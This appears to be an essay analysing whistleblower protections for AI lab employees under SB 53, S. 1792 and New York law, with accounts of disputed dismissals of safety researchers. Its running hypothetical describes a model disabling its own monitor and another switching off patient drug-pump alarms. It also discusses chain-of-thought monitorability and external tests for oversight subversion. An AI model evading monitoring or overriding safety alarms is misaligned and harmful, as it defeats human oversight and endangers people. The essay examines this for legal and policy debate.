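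Hubinger may well be a supervisor, in which case labour law would not protect him, and his public statement would not count as a protected report under SB 53. There is no public sign that Anthropic punished him, most likely because he has bargaining power. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), competition for talent had pushed some researchers' pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and researchers can get considerable freedom to speak publicly. This freedom depends on the employer's tolerance, and a less sought-after employee may not have it.

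Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. Coxon's resignation was only part of the reason. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, staff at several labs had met to discuss what to do, and many already agreed that AI was being built too quickly. But as one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public." Once his resignation had made the private discussion public, employees urged their executives to pause development.

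On October 5 he testified before the New York City Council at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin. He told members that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely. All three had already left their companies. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also appeared and stressed their focus on safety.

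A current employee in New York might have been able to testify with legal protection, because the state's Labor Law 740 counts an elected local body as a public body and protects testimony at a hearing as well as reports. But the danger must still be specific, and general fears about the industry might not be enough. The council was also considering a bill that would give whistleblowers part of the fines recovered from AI companies whose violations they report, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The bill would reward some reports to officials, but it would not protect anyone for talking to the press.

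Coxon's experience is good evidence that an insider can influence public debate without leaking anything, but weaker evidence that the public gets the information it needs this way. He offered an informed opinion, which opponents dismissed as part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies. The researcher's test result would be harder to dismiss, but resigning would not free her to publish it, because her confidentiality agreement would still apply. She would also lose access to the evidence that could show whether the problem was getting worse.

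Ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Coxon called his OpenAI stake "blood money" at a Stanford event but said he would keep it. After public ridicule, he promised to donate its full value to AI safety organisations. On the day trading began, he was outside Anthropic's headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on models that can build their successors without human help. In an interview with AFP, carried in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he accused Anthropic of planning to start building such models as early as 2027. He hoped to work for a non-profit, but doubted that there was enough time left for safety research and thought that only political action would slow the companies down.

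## Whether the danger must also be a breach of law

Coxon never accused Anthropic of breaking a law, and most warnings from AI lab staff likewise involve no alleged violation. Whether a statute protects such warnings depends on which reports it covers. It can cover only reports of suspected violations, as section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code does. It can also cover reports of serious dangers that involve no violation, or it can cover any safety concern that an employee raises in good faith.

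### Violations, dangers and good-faith concerns

Employers have good reasons to prefer a rule that covers only suspected violations of law. A company can look up the laws that apply to it and teach its managers which complaints they must not punish. It can't do this as easily with dangers, especially if it runs a safety team whose job is to write about them. If every memo on a model's faults were a protected report, the lab would risk a lawsuit whenever it reassigned or dismissed a member of that team.

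There is also a democratic argument for the rule. Risky research is legal until legislators forbid it, and an employee who thinks they have been too permissive has no more right than other citizens to overrule them. The rule also has a practical basis, since officials can usually act on a report of a violation but can't always act on a report of a lawful danger.

These arguments are strongest in an industry such as banking, where detailed rules cover most of what can go wrong. Few rules apply to frontier AI. SB 53 mostly requires labs to report incidents and publish information about their safety practices, and no American statute sets a level of danger at which a lab must stop training a model. So an employee who reports that her lab disclosed an incident a day late has clearer protection than one who reports that a model can switch off its monitor.

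The line between legal and illegal conduct is also less predictable than employers might hope. Until a court rules on Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, neither a lab nor its staff can be sure whether reckless testing is already illegal.

If the law protects employees who warn of serious dangers, even legal ones, legislators can hear about those dangers in time to act. Congress can't regulate a hazard that only a lab's staff know about, and it is less likely to find out if staff are protected only once the hazard is illegal. Sayidali and colleagues argue that financial whistleblower laws came too late for this reason, and that AI legislation shouldn't wait for a scandal like Enron. The drawback is that a judge has to decide whether a danger was serious enough, when specialists may disagree about whether it exists at all.

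If the law protected every concern raised in good faith, an employee wouldn't have to guess whether a judge would find the danger serious enough. She often reports a strange test result because she can't tell how serious it is. If the law protects only reports of grave dangers, a cautious person will wait for a clearer result, and by then the lab may have released the model. OpenAI already promises in its internal policy to protect employees who raise such concerns in good faith.

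A good-faith standard can be abused because sincerity is easy to claim and hard to disprove. An employee who expects to lose his job could email his manager a vague worry about safety and later call his dismissal retaliation. Weak reports to officials are also more burdensome than weak reports to managers, because they can lead to months of subpoenas. A legislature could reasonably accept good faith for internal reports and require more than good faith for reports made outside the company.

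### Good faith and reasonable belief

Good faith mainly requires honesty, while reasonable belief also requires evidence that could support the report. Under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, a court asks whether a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the employee's conclusion from the essential facts the employee knew or could easily have found out.

Suppose the researcher notices during a test that the monitoring software has stopped, concludes that the model disabled it, and immediately reports this. The software had actually crashed an hour before the test began, and she could have learned this from its log in a minute. She acted in good faith, but she may fail the reasonable-belief test because she could easily have checked. If the log was missing or ambiguous, she would probably still be protected despite her mistake.

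The word "could" helps employees when experts disagree. The researcher needs to show only that a sensible person might draw her conclusion from the evidence. She doesn't have to show that most specialists would share her view, or that her managers were unreasonable to reject it.

An employee can also have a reasonable belief and a bad motive. A researcher who resents her manager, for example, may have excellent evidence against him. Some laws that require good faith have let employers focus a case on the employee's motive. Congress made clear in 2012 that a federal employee's motive doesn't disqualify her disclosure. Britain stopped requiring good faith in 2013, although a tribunal can still reduce the compensation of someone who lacked it.

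### What makes a danger "substantial and specific"

The federal standard dates from 1978, when Congress first protected civil servants who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A Senate committee explained that the phrase would cover an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who reported that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained in general terms that the agency was failing to protect the environment.

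Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, tested the standard in court. The government dismissed her in 2004 after she told the *Washington Post* that her force had too few officers. She gave the example of a parkway where accidents had increased and two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, and held in 2010 that her warnings about public safety qualified for protection. She later got her job back.

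Road accidents and understaffed parks are serious but not catastrophic, so *Chambers* supports the point by Sayidali and colleagues that courts have never required a catastrophe under this standard. But the same court said that a danger doesn't qualify if it could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions, and a lab would quote that sentence in almost any lawsuit about AI risk.

SB 53 uses nearly the same wording. It protects a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic ...". The difference is that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

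The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) goes back to the federal phrase and adds national security to public health and safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths. But it protects reports of an "AI violation", defined as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose. Read literally, the second part covers a company's poor response to a danger, but not the danger itself.

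That could matter to the researcher, because when she wrote her memo her managers had not yet had a chance to respond, so they had not failed to. A court would probably try to avoid leaving her unprotected, since the bill is clearly meant to cover reports to supervisors. She could also argue that training a model behind a faulty monitor was already a failure. Her case would be stronger once her managers had read the memo and continued the run. Even then, the lab would argue that it had responded "appropriately" because it considered her finding and made a reasonable decision.

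S. 1792 also covers an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire an advanced AI system. An employee who reports one doesn't have to show any danger to the public. If the monitoring software that the model disabled also helped protect its weights from theft, the researcher could rely on this definition instead.

### The researcher's finding and a smaller danger

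The researcher's original finding resembles the nuclear engineer's. She has found that a safeguard doesn't work in an identified model during an ongoing training run, which makes the danger fairly specific even though she isn't predicting a disaster on a particular day. The lab would argue that the danger becomes substantial only if the model also does something harmful while nobody is watching. Coxon's warning about the whole industry is closer to the complaint about the Environmental Protection Agency.

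Now suppose that a hospital group will start using the model next month to watch over patients' drug pumps. In tests the model sometimes switches off an alarm that it should leave on. The researcher calculates that this could kill about ten patients before anyone noticed, and her managers decline to delay the launch. The standards would treat her two warnings as follows, assuming that each law applied to her:

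| Standard | The model can disable its monitor | The model could kill about ten patients |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected violations only | Only if she can point to a breach, for example of the lab's published safety framework | Only if she can point to a breach, for example of the rules on medical devices |
| SB 53's danger ground | Perhaps, if she can connect it to an incident above the threshold | No |
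| "Substantial and specific danger" | Probably | Very likely |
| S. 1792 | Probably, once her managers have decided to continue | Very likely, once her managers have declined to act |
| Any good-faith safety concern | Yes | Yes |

A warning about the smaller danger, a likely accident next month, fits the federal wording better because it is easier to substantiate. The researcher can name the hospitals, the date and the fault, and she can estimate the number of deaths from her test results. SB 53's danger ground doesn't cover this warning because ten deaths are too few, though it can cover a warning about a remote catastrophe that nobody can measure.

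The threshold is easier to justify as a limit on what a lab must publish than as a limit on what its staff may report. Other regulators already deal with ordinary product dangers, and California wrote SB 53 for disasters that those regulators might miss. But an employee who discovers a fault doesn't yet know how many people it could hurt, and punishing her because her report turns out to concern only ten deaths doesn't make anyone safer.

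### How S. 1792 would work

S. 1792 would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer engaged in commerce, regardless of its revenue or computing power. The bill's definition of AI is very broad, though it exempts common products with AI inside them, such as word processors. A hospital administrator who reported the drug-pump problem could therefore have the same rights as the researcher who found it. The bill does not exclude statements that an employee makes as part of her job.

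An independent consultant whom the lab pays to test models would count as a contractor. The staff of an outside evaluation organisation are in a weaker position, because the bill would protect them from their own employer but wouldn't stop the lab from ending the organisation's access over a report the lab disliked.

The bill protects people who give information to:

- an appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General;
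- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- a member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or someone else at the company whom they reasonably believe can investigate or deal with the problem.

It also protects people who testify or assist in an official investigation. It doesn't cover reports to the press. It is unclear whether it covers reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. The centre belongs to an agency that sets technical standards and does not regulate companies, so a lab could argue that a report to the centre was not a report to a "regulatory" agency. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the centre.

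The bill forbids an employer to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against someone for making a protected report. This extends to "post-employment" terms, so it should stop a lab from cancelling a former employee's vested equity because she wrote to Congress. It would not have protected Kokotajlo's equity if he criticised OpenAI in interviews, because newspapers aren't among the recipients it covers.

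An employee who suffered retaliation would proceed in these steps:

1. She complains to the Secretary of Labor. The procedure is the one Congress created for airline workers who report safety problems, including its rules on who must prove what.
2. If the department reaches no final decision within 180 days, and she didn't cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court. Either side can ask for a jury.
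3. If she wins, she gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

Under the bill, an employee can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and the airline procedure that the bill borrows gives workers 90 days to complain. Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim, compared with three under the Whistleblower Protection Act, but this could mislead them because the six years apply only to lawsuits. A court might find a way around the 90-day limit, but an employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer could be barred from suing.

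No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't force a whistleblower into private arbitration first. This may be the most useful clause in the bill for lab staff who have signed broad confidentiality agreements. Disclosing trade secrets remains a problem because the bill protects only a "lawful act". The federal trade-secret immunity would still require a suspected violation of law, and a failure to deal with a danger doesn't become one just because the bill calls it an "AI violation".

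### The attempt to pass it in September 2026

S. 1792 has sponsors from both parties, and the Office of Senator Coons (2025) listed six endorsing organisations, including whistleblower and AI safety groups. But the bill has made little progress since Grassley introduced it in May 2025. Bill Cassidy chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, which handles health, education and labour, while Grassley chairs a different committee. According to the Office of Senator Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill.

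In late September 2026 Grassley tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure requires no debate or recorded vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. The attempt failed, and it isn't publicly known who blocked it or why.

Two better-documented objections from the same month concerned other bills. Republican Rand Paul blocked a bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Paul thought the open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reports that a Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill by Democrat Mark Warner. Paul's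 point could also be raised against S. 1792, because it defines AI so broadly, but a duty not to punish people would burden a hospital or a search company much less than a duty to redesign its software.

The bill was still pending on November 5, with no public sign of progress by early December. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That may help a bill that several Democrats sponsored, but Grassley will lose his chairmanship.

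In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Lawmakers were still negotiating that bill in November, and most of the public argument was about chip exports to China.

### Changes that would strengthen the bill

Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest proposal so far, but they don't think it deals with everything that keeps AI insiders quiet. They want Congress to fill the gaps with tools that other federal whistleblower laws already use. They credit the defence amendment with extending protection to contractors, although S. 1792 as introduced already covers independent contractors.

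Securities law offers two obvious tools: rewards for whistleblowers and a rule against agreements that silence them. Legal 500 notes that S. 1792 offers no rewards. A reward could matter to an employee whose savings are mostly shares in the company she is reporting. But rewards would be hard to design for dangers that break no law, because there would be no fine to fund them.

A rule against silencing agreements would be easier to add. S. 1792 would make these agreements unenforceable but wouldn't punish a company for asking staff to sign them. A departing employee who doesn't know the law may think the agreement binds her and keep quiet, without the company ever having to go to court.

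Congress could also fix the problems in the bill's wording without deciding how dangerous AI is. It could protect reports of the danger itself as well as reports of the company's response to it, give people more than 90 days to complain, and extend the trade-secret immunity to any report the bill protects.

### How federal preemption could change the answer

Congress can also preempt, or displace, state laws. S. 1792 has no preemption clause, so its protections would add to those of California and New York. Two broader proposals would replace some state rules on AI, and they could change what lab staff may safely report even if they never mention retaliation.

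The first is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican) developed from a larger draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. Trahan's office said it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

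SB 53's rules against retaliation are part of California's frontier safety law, so the FRONTIER Act might displace them along with the rest of that law. The Great American AI Act had its own whistleblower protections, and if the final FRONTIER Act includes them, they would replace the state protections for lab staff in California. If it displaces all of SB 53 without including them, those staff would lose their only state protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

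Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law. It covers violations of federal as well as state law, so an employee in California who reported a breach of the FRONTIER Act could rely on it. New York's Labor Law 740 is also a general employment law, and it protects reports of danger. Preemption could therefore leave a researcher in New York with protection for such reports that her colleague in San Francisco had lost.

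The second proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among members of Congress in autumn 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relayed a report by Politico, the bill would require frontier developers to maintain whistleblower protections and would override state rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. A duty to "maintain" protections could mean anything from a right to sue to an unenforceable internal policy.

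Anthropic denies that it wants to remove state whistleblower laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a statement by the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino. He wrote that the draft bill lets states deal with "protection of children and whistleblower laws" and favours state powers where the text is ambiguous. He also said that Anthropic would revise the language on preemption.

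Even if SB 53's whistleblower rules survived, they might protect less. Wiblin objects that the draft would stop states from requiring labs to publish safety plans and report incidents. An employee in California could then no longer report a breach of those requirements. She would have to rely on SB 53's protection for reports of danger, or find a breach of the new federal rules and use section 1102.5.

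How much those federal rules would help her depends partly on how many there are. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. The FRONTIER Act would give officials strong powers to make detailed rules, and Anthropic's draft would give them almost none. Bullock saw a case for limiting those powers if one distrusts the executive branch. But with fewer detailed rules, employees would have fewer violations to report, so a law that protected only reports of violations would protect them less.

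By December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal law, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. This should be safer for California's staff, but courts may find it hard to decide which whistleblower law is stricter. For example, SB 53 offers an early court order against retaliation but covers only safety staff and only catastrophic dangers, while a federal law might cover everyone at the lab but offer no early order. Congress could avoid the comparison by stating that the act preempts no state whistleblower protections.

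## Whether a dismissed employee can prove retaliation

Even the broadest whistleblower statute helps a dismissed employee only if she can connect her dismissal to her warning. The lab will usually give another reason for firing her, such as poor performance or careless handling of secrets, so the result may depend on what each side has to prove.

Under most of these statutes, the employee has to prove four things:

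1. She made a protected report, meaning one on a subject and to an audience that the statute covers.
2. The employer knew or suspected that she had made it.
3. The employer took action against her.
4. The report helped to cause that action.

Suppose the lab dismisses the safety researcher six weeks after her memo. She can easily show that her managers knew about the memo, because they answered it. An employee who used an anonymous channel would find this harder, since the company can say it never learned who she was. A dismissal is plainly an action against her. If the lab had only given her less computing power for her tests, it could call that an ordinary research decision.

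Causation is usually the hardest part to prove, because the employee has to infer the employer's reasons. She might point to good reviews before her complaint, sudden scrutiny of her mistakes after it, or colleagues who kept their jobs after breaking the same rule she did. A dismissal soon after the complaint also helps her case, unless the lab was already planning it. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that carrying out a step the employer was already considering before the complaint is not evidence of retaliation.

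### "Contributing factor" and "clear and convincing evidence"

In much of American employment law, an employee must prove that she would have kept her job if she had not complained. Lawyers call this but-for causation. An employer with several reasons for a dismissal has a good chance of winning under this rule, because the other reasons might have been enough on their own.

Many whistleblower statutes use an easier test, which requires the employee to show only that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. Under this standard, the employer's account must be highly probable, not just more likely than not.

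| Law | What the employee must show about her report | What the employer must then show |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and California Labor Code 1102.5 | It was a contributing factor | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act and federal contractor statutes | It was a contributing factor | The same |
| S. 1792, if Congress passes it | It was a contributing factor | The same |
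| First Amendment, for public employees | It was a motivating factor | That it would more likely than not have acted anyway |
| National Labor Relations Act | It was a motivating factor | That it would more likely than not have acted anyway |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, for complaints of discrimination | She would have kept her job without it | Nothing, because the employee has to prove the whole case |

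The Supreme Court explained the contributing-factor test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank, and SEC rules required him to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew the research and that this was illegal. The supervisor, who had recently given Murray a very good review, then recommended cutting his job or moving him to a post that needed no certification. UBS fired him in February 2012, citing financial difficulties. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not proved "retaliatory intent".

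The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An employee has to prove that the report contributed to the decision, but not that anyone wanted to punish him for it. Under *Murray*, a manager's sincere belief that the employee would be happier in another job is no defence. Managers at an AI lab could easily believe this about a researcher who keeps objecting to training runs. To decide whether the employer would have acted anyway, a court asks whether the employer would have kept an otherwise identical employee who had made no report.

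Murray's case also shows that an employee's victory at trial may not last. In February 2025, thirteen years after he lost his job, the appeals court overturned the verdict again, by two votes to one, and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that Murray's report counted if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The majority thought this let jurors find for Murray without deciding that the report actually had any effect.

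California's general whistleblower law has a similar test. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint salesman claimed that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that the company would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline and was later fired, officially for poor performance. The California Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove this explanation false, because his report could have contributed to the dismissal even if his performance was poor.

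SB 53 gives the same advantage to the safety staff it covers. If the researcher shows that her report to a manager contributed to her dismissal, the lab needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". The lab has to meet this demanding standard only if she first proves that her report was protected. If a judge decides that she had no reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger, the lab does not have to justify the dismissal under SB 53.

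### How often whistleblowers win

Few employees who bring federal whistleblower complaints win a formal decision. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the legal scholar Richard Moberly examined the Labor Department's decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in its first three years. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5% of those that reached an administrative judge. These rates were low even though the Act already used the contributing-factor test. Moberly concluded that officials had read the Act's protections narrowly and sometimes misapplied the burden of proof.

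His figures are old and cover reports of corporate fraud, so an AI researcher can't use them to estimate her odds. They also leave out settlements, which are much more common than rulings for employees in the department's more recent statistics. An employer may settle because it expects to lose or because a lawyer costs more than the settlement. Filing a complaint is free, so the total also includes many weak cases. The low rates are still a reason not to assume that a favourable burden of proof makes these cases easy. Many employees fail before the burden of proof matters, because they missed a deadline or the law did not cover their report.

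There is no comparable record for SB 53, whose protections took effect in January 2026.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. The researchers believe it was because of their safety work. OpenAI denies this and accuses them of mishandling sensitive information. No court or agency has decided who is right.

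All three had worked on keeping AI models "monitorable". Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and people can read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to do this. In the summer of 2026, they worried that labs would adopt designs that let a model reason for longer without writing these steps down.

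The fullest account of what followed is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

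Meanwhile OpenAI had let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the main technical contact. He says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

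On September 1 the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began to investigate the leak within weeks, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of their Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the researchers into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

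They describe being given different reasons:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property | He never shared any |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with an outsider through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
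| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. It said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

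On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied being the source of the story and wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models and support open discussion with safety researchers elsewhere. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

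OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and agreed that the whole industry should keep its models monitorable. OpenAI also told NPR that the researchers had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI has not publicly explained what information the researchers mishandled, or how.

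### Pressure from Congress

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas sent a letter about the case (Constantin 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, why this justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the executives had replied that the tests had to move quickly.

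The letter asked for a reply by November 13, but none is publicly known. OpenAI had no legal duty to reply because Casar's party was in the minority. Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas in January 2027, as *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes. A committee could then demand the investigation file, but it could not give anyone their job back.

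### What a court would have to decide

None of the three researchers is publicly known to have sued. If they sued under SB 53, they would probably qualify as covered employees, because they worked on the kinds of risk the law addresses. They could also rely on some reports they made inside the company. Balesni's proposal reached a board member and an executive, and Korbak wrote when he announced his dismissal that he had been raising concerns about monitoring for months, as The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports.

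OpenAI would probably first argue that these were contributions to a research debate rather than reports of a specific danger. That is a serious objection to a claim based on the proposal, which mostly concerned designs that companies might later adopt. A warning that Astra itself was becoming hard to monitor would be more specific.

To show causation, the researchers could point out that OpenAI fired three prominent internal critics at the same time and, by their account, put no reasons in writing. They could also argue that the company has left Wang's explanation unsupported, because it says it did not object to her access to the email account. But OpenAI could have accepted her access and still objected to what she did with an email, and it has not said whether that was its objection.

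OpenAI's best evidence would be that it tolerated the researchers' criticism for months and acted only after a newspaper-style leak about its most secret work. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed the July letter on slowing development that Wang supported, so her signature alone doesn't explain why OpenAI singled her out. The company could strengthen this argument by showing that it had also fired people who used unapproved channels but had never raised a safety concern.

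A court could also find that none of the three leaked anything and still rule for OpenAI. An at-will employer may fire someone it honestly but wrongly suspects of leaking, and doing so is not retaliation for a safety report. Balesni wrote on X that part of him hoped the explanation was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If that is what happened, he would probably lose a retaliation claim. He would have a better chance if investigators suspected him partly because he had argued for more openness, since his protected reports might then have contributed to the decision.

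Losing the Signal messages could hurt both sides. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, where many people do use them. But the deleted messages might have shown that he told Greenblatt nothing secret. OpenAI can't use them to prove a leak either, and once the employer needs clear and convincing evidence, gaps in the record count mostly against it.

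The public evidence is too thin to tell whether OpenAI retaliated. Its refusal to give details is suspicious but not strong evidence, because employers often keep personnel matters private and a detailed answer might reveal the secrets it wants to protect. In court, OpenAI would have to give details, at least under seal.

### Other disputed dismissals

The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led OpenAI's product policy, raises the same problem of proof but involves no dispute about secrets. She had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexually explicit content. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), OpenAI fired her in early January 2026 for alleged sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI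 told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Under a whistleblower statute, the true reason for Beiermeister's dismissal would matter only if she first showed that her objections were protected. Harm to users from explicit chatbots is far from SB 53's definition of catastrophe, so she would probably need to have reported a suspected violation of law, such as a rule protecting children. Even then, a well-documented discrimination complaint from the colleague would give OpenAI a strong defence, because a company would probably dismiss a manager for serious discrimination whatever she thought of its products. A complaint that surfaced only after she had objected would be less convincing. No lawsuit is publicly known.

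Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, had sent board members a memo about weak security. In an interview that June, he claimed that OpenAI had made clear the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI also accused him of leaking because he had given three outside researchers a document on safety planning for comment. He maintained that he had removed anything sensitive from it. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

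If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he had direct evidence that a warning contributed to the decision to fire him. Korbak and his colleagues lack such evidence. The risk of creating it gives a cautious employer a reason to say as little as possible when it fires someone. A lawsuit can force the employer to say more, because the employee can demand internal messages and question managers under oath. A dismissed xAI worker filed a lawsuit, *Kim v. X.AI*, in June 2026.

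### When a warning goes to an outside evaluator

American whistleblower statutes seldom name people like Aschenbrenner's outside readers or Korbak's contacts at METR as recipients of protected disclosures. Yet labs invite outside evaluators to look for dangers. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered deception and attempts to subvert oversight, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. Evaluators can do this work much better if employees tell them where to look.

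Suppose the safety researcher's lab has hired an evaluator to examine the training run, and she tells the evaluator that the model can disable its monitor. If the lab assigned her to answer the evaluator's questions, the conversation is authorised work and she has broken no promise. But SB 53 may still not protect her if her managers dismiss her for what she said, because an evaluator is neither a public authority nor one of the people inside the company whom the law lists.

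An employee who warns the evaluator has better legal protection if she also raises her concern with someone in authority at the lab, even if this seems pointless because they have already rejected it. A Signal message sent only to the evaluator doesn't reach anyone SB 53 names. If she posts the warning in a shared channel that includes her supervisor, it counts as a report to the supervisor, no matter who else reads it.

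She could also argue that an evaluator counts as an internal recipient. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct, and a lab may have contracted an evaluator to investigate an incident. The argument is untested, and evaluators would have mixed feelings about it because the value of their findings depends on their independence from the lab. It would also help her only if the lab had publicly traded securities and she reported something like fraud on shareholders.

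An employee who reports to a government evaluator can more easily claim protection under SB 53, because the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation may count as a "federal authority".

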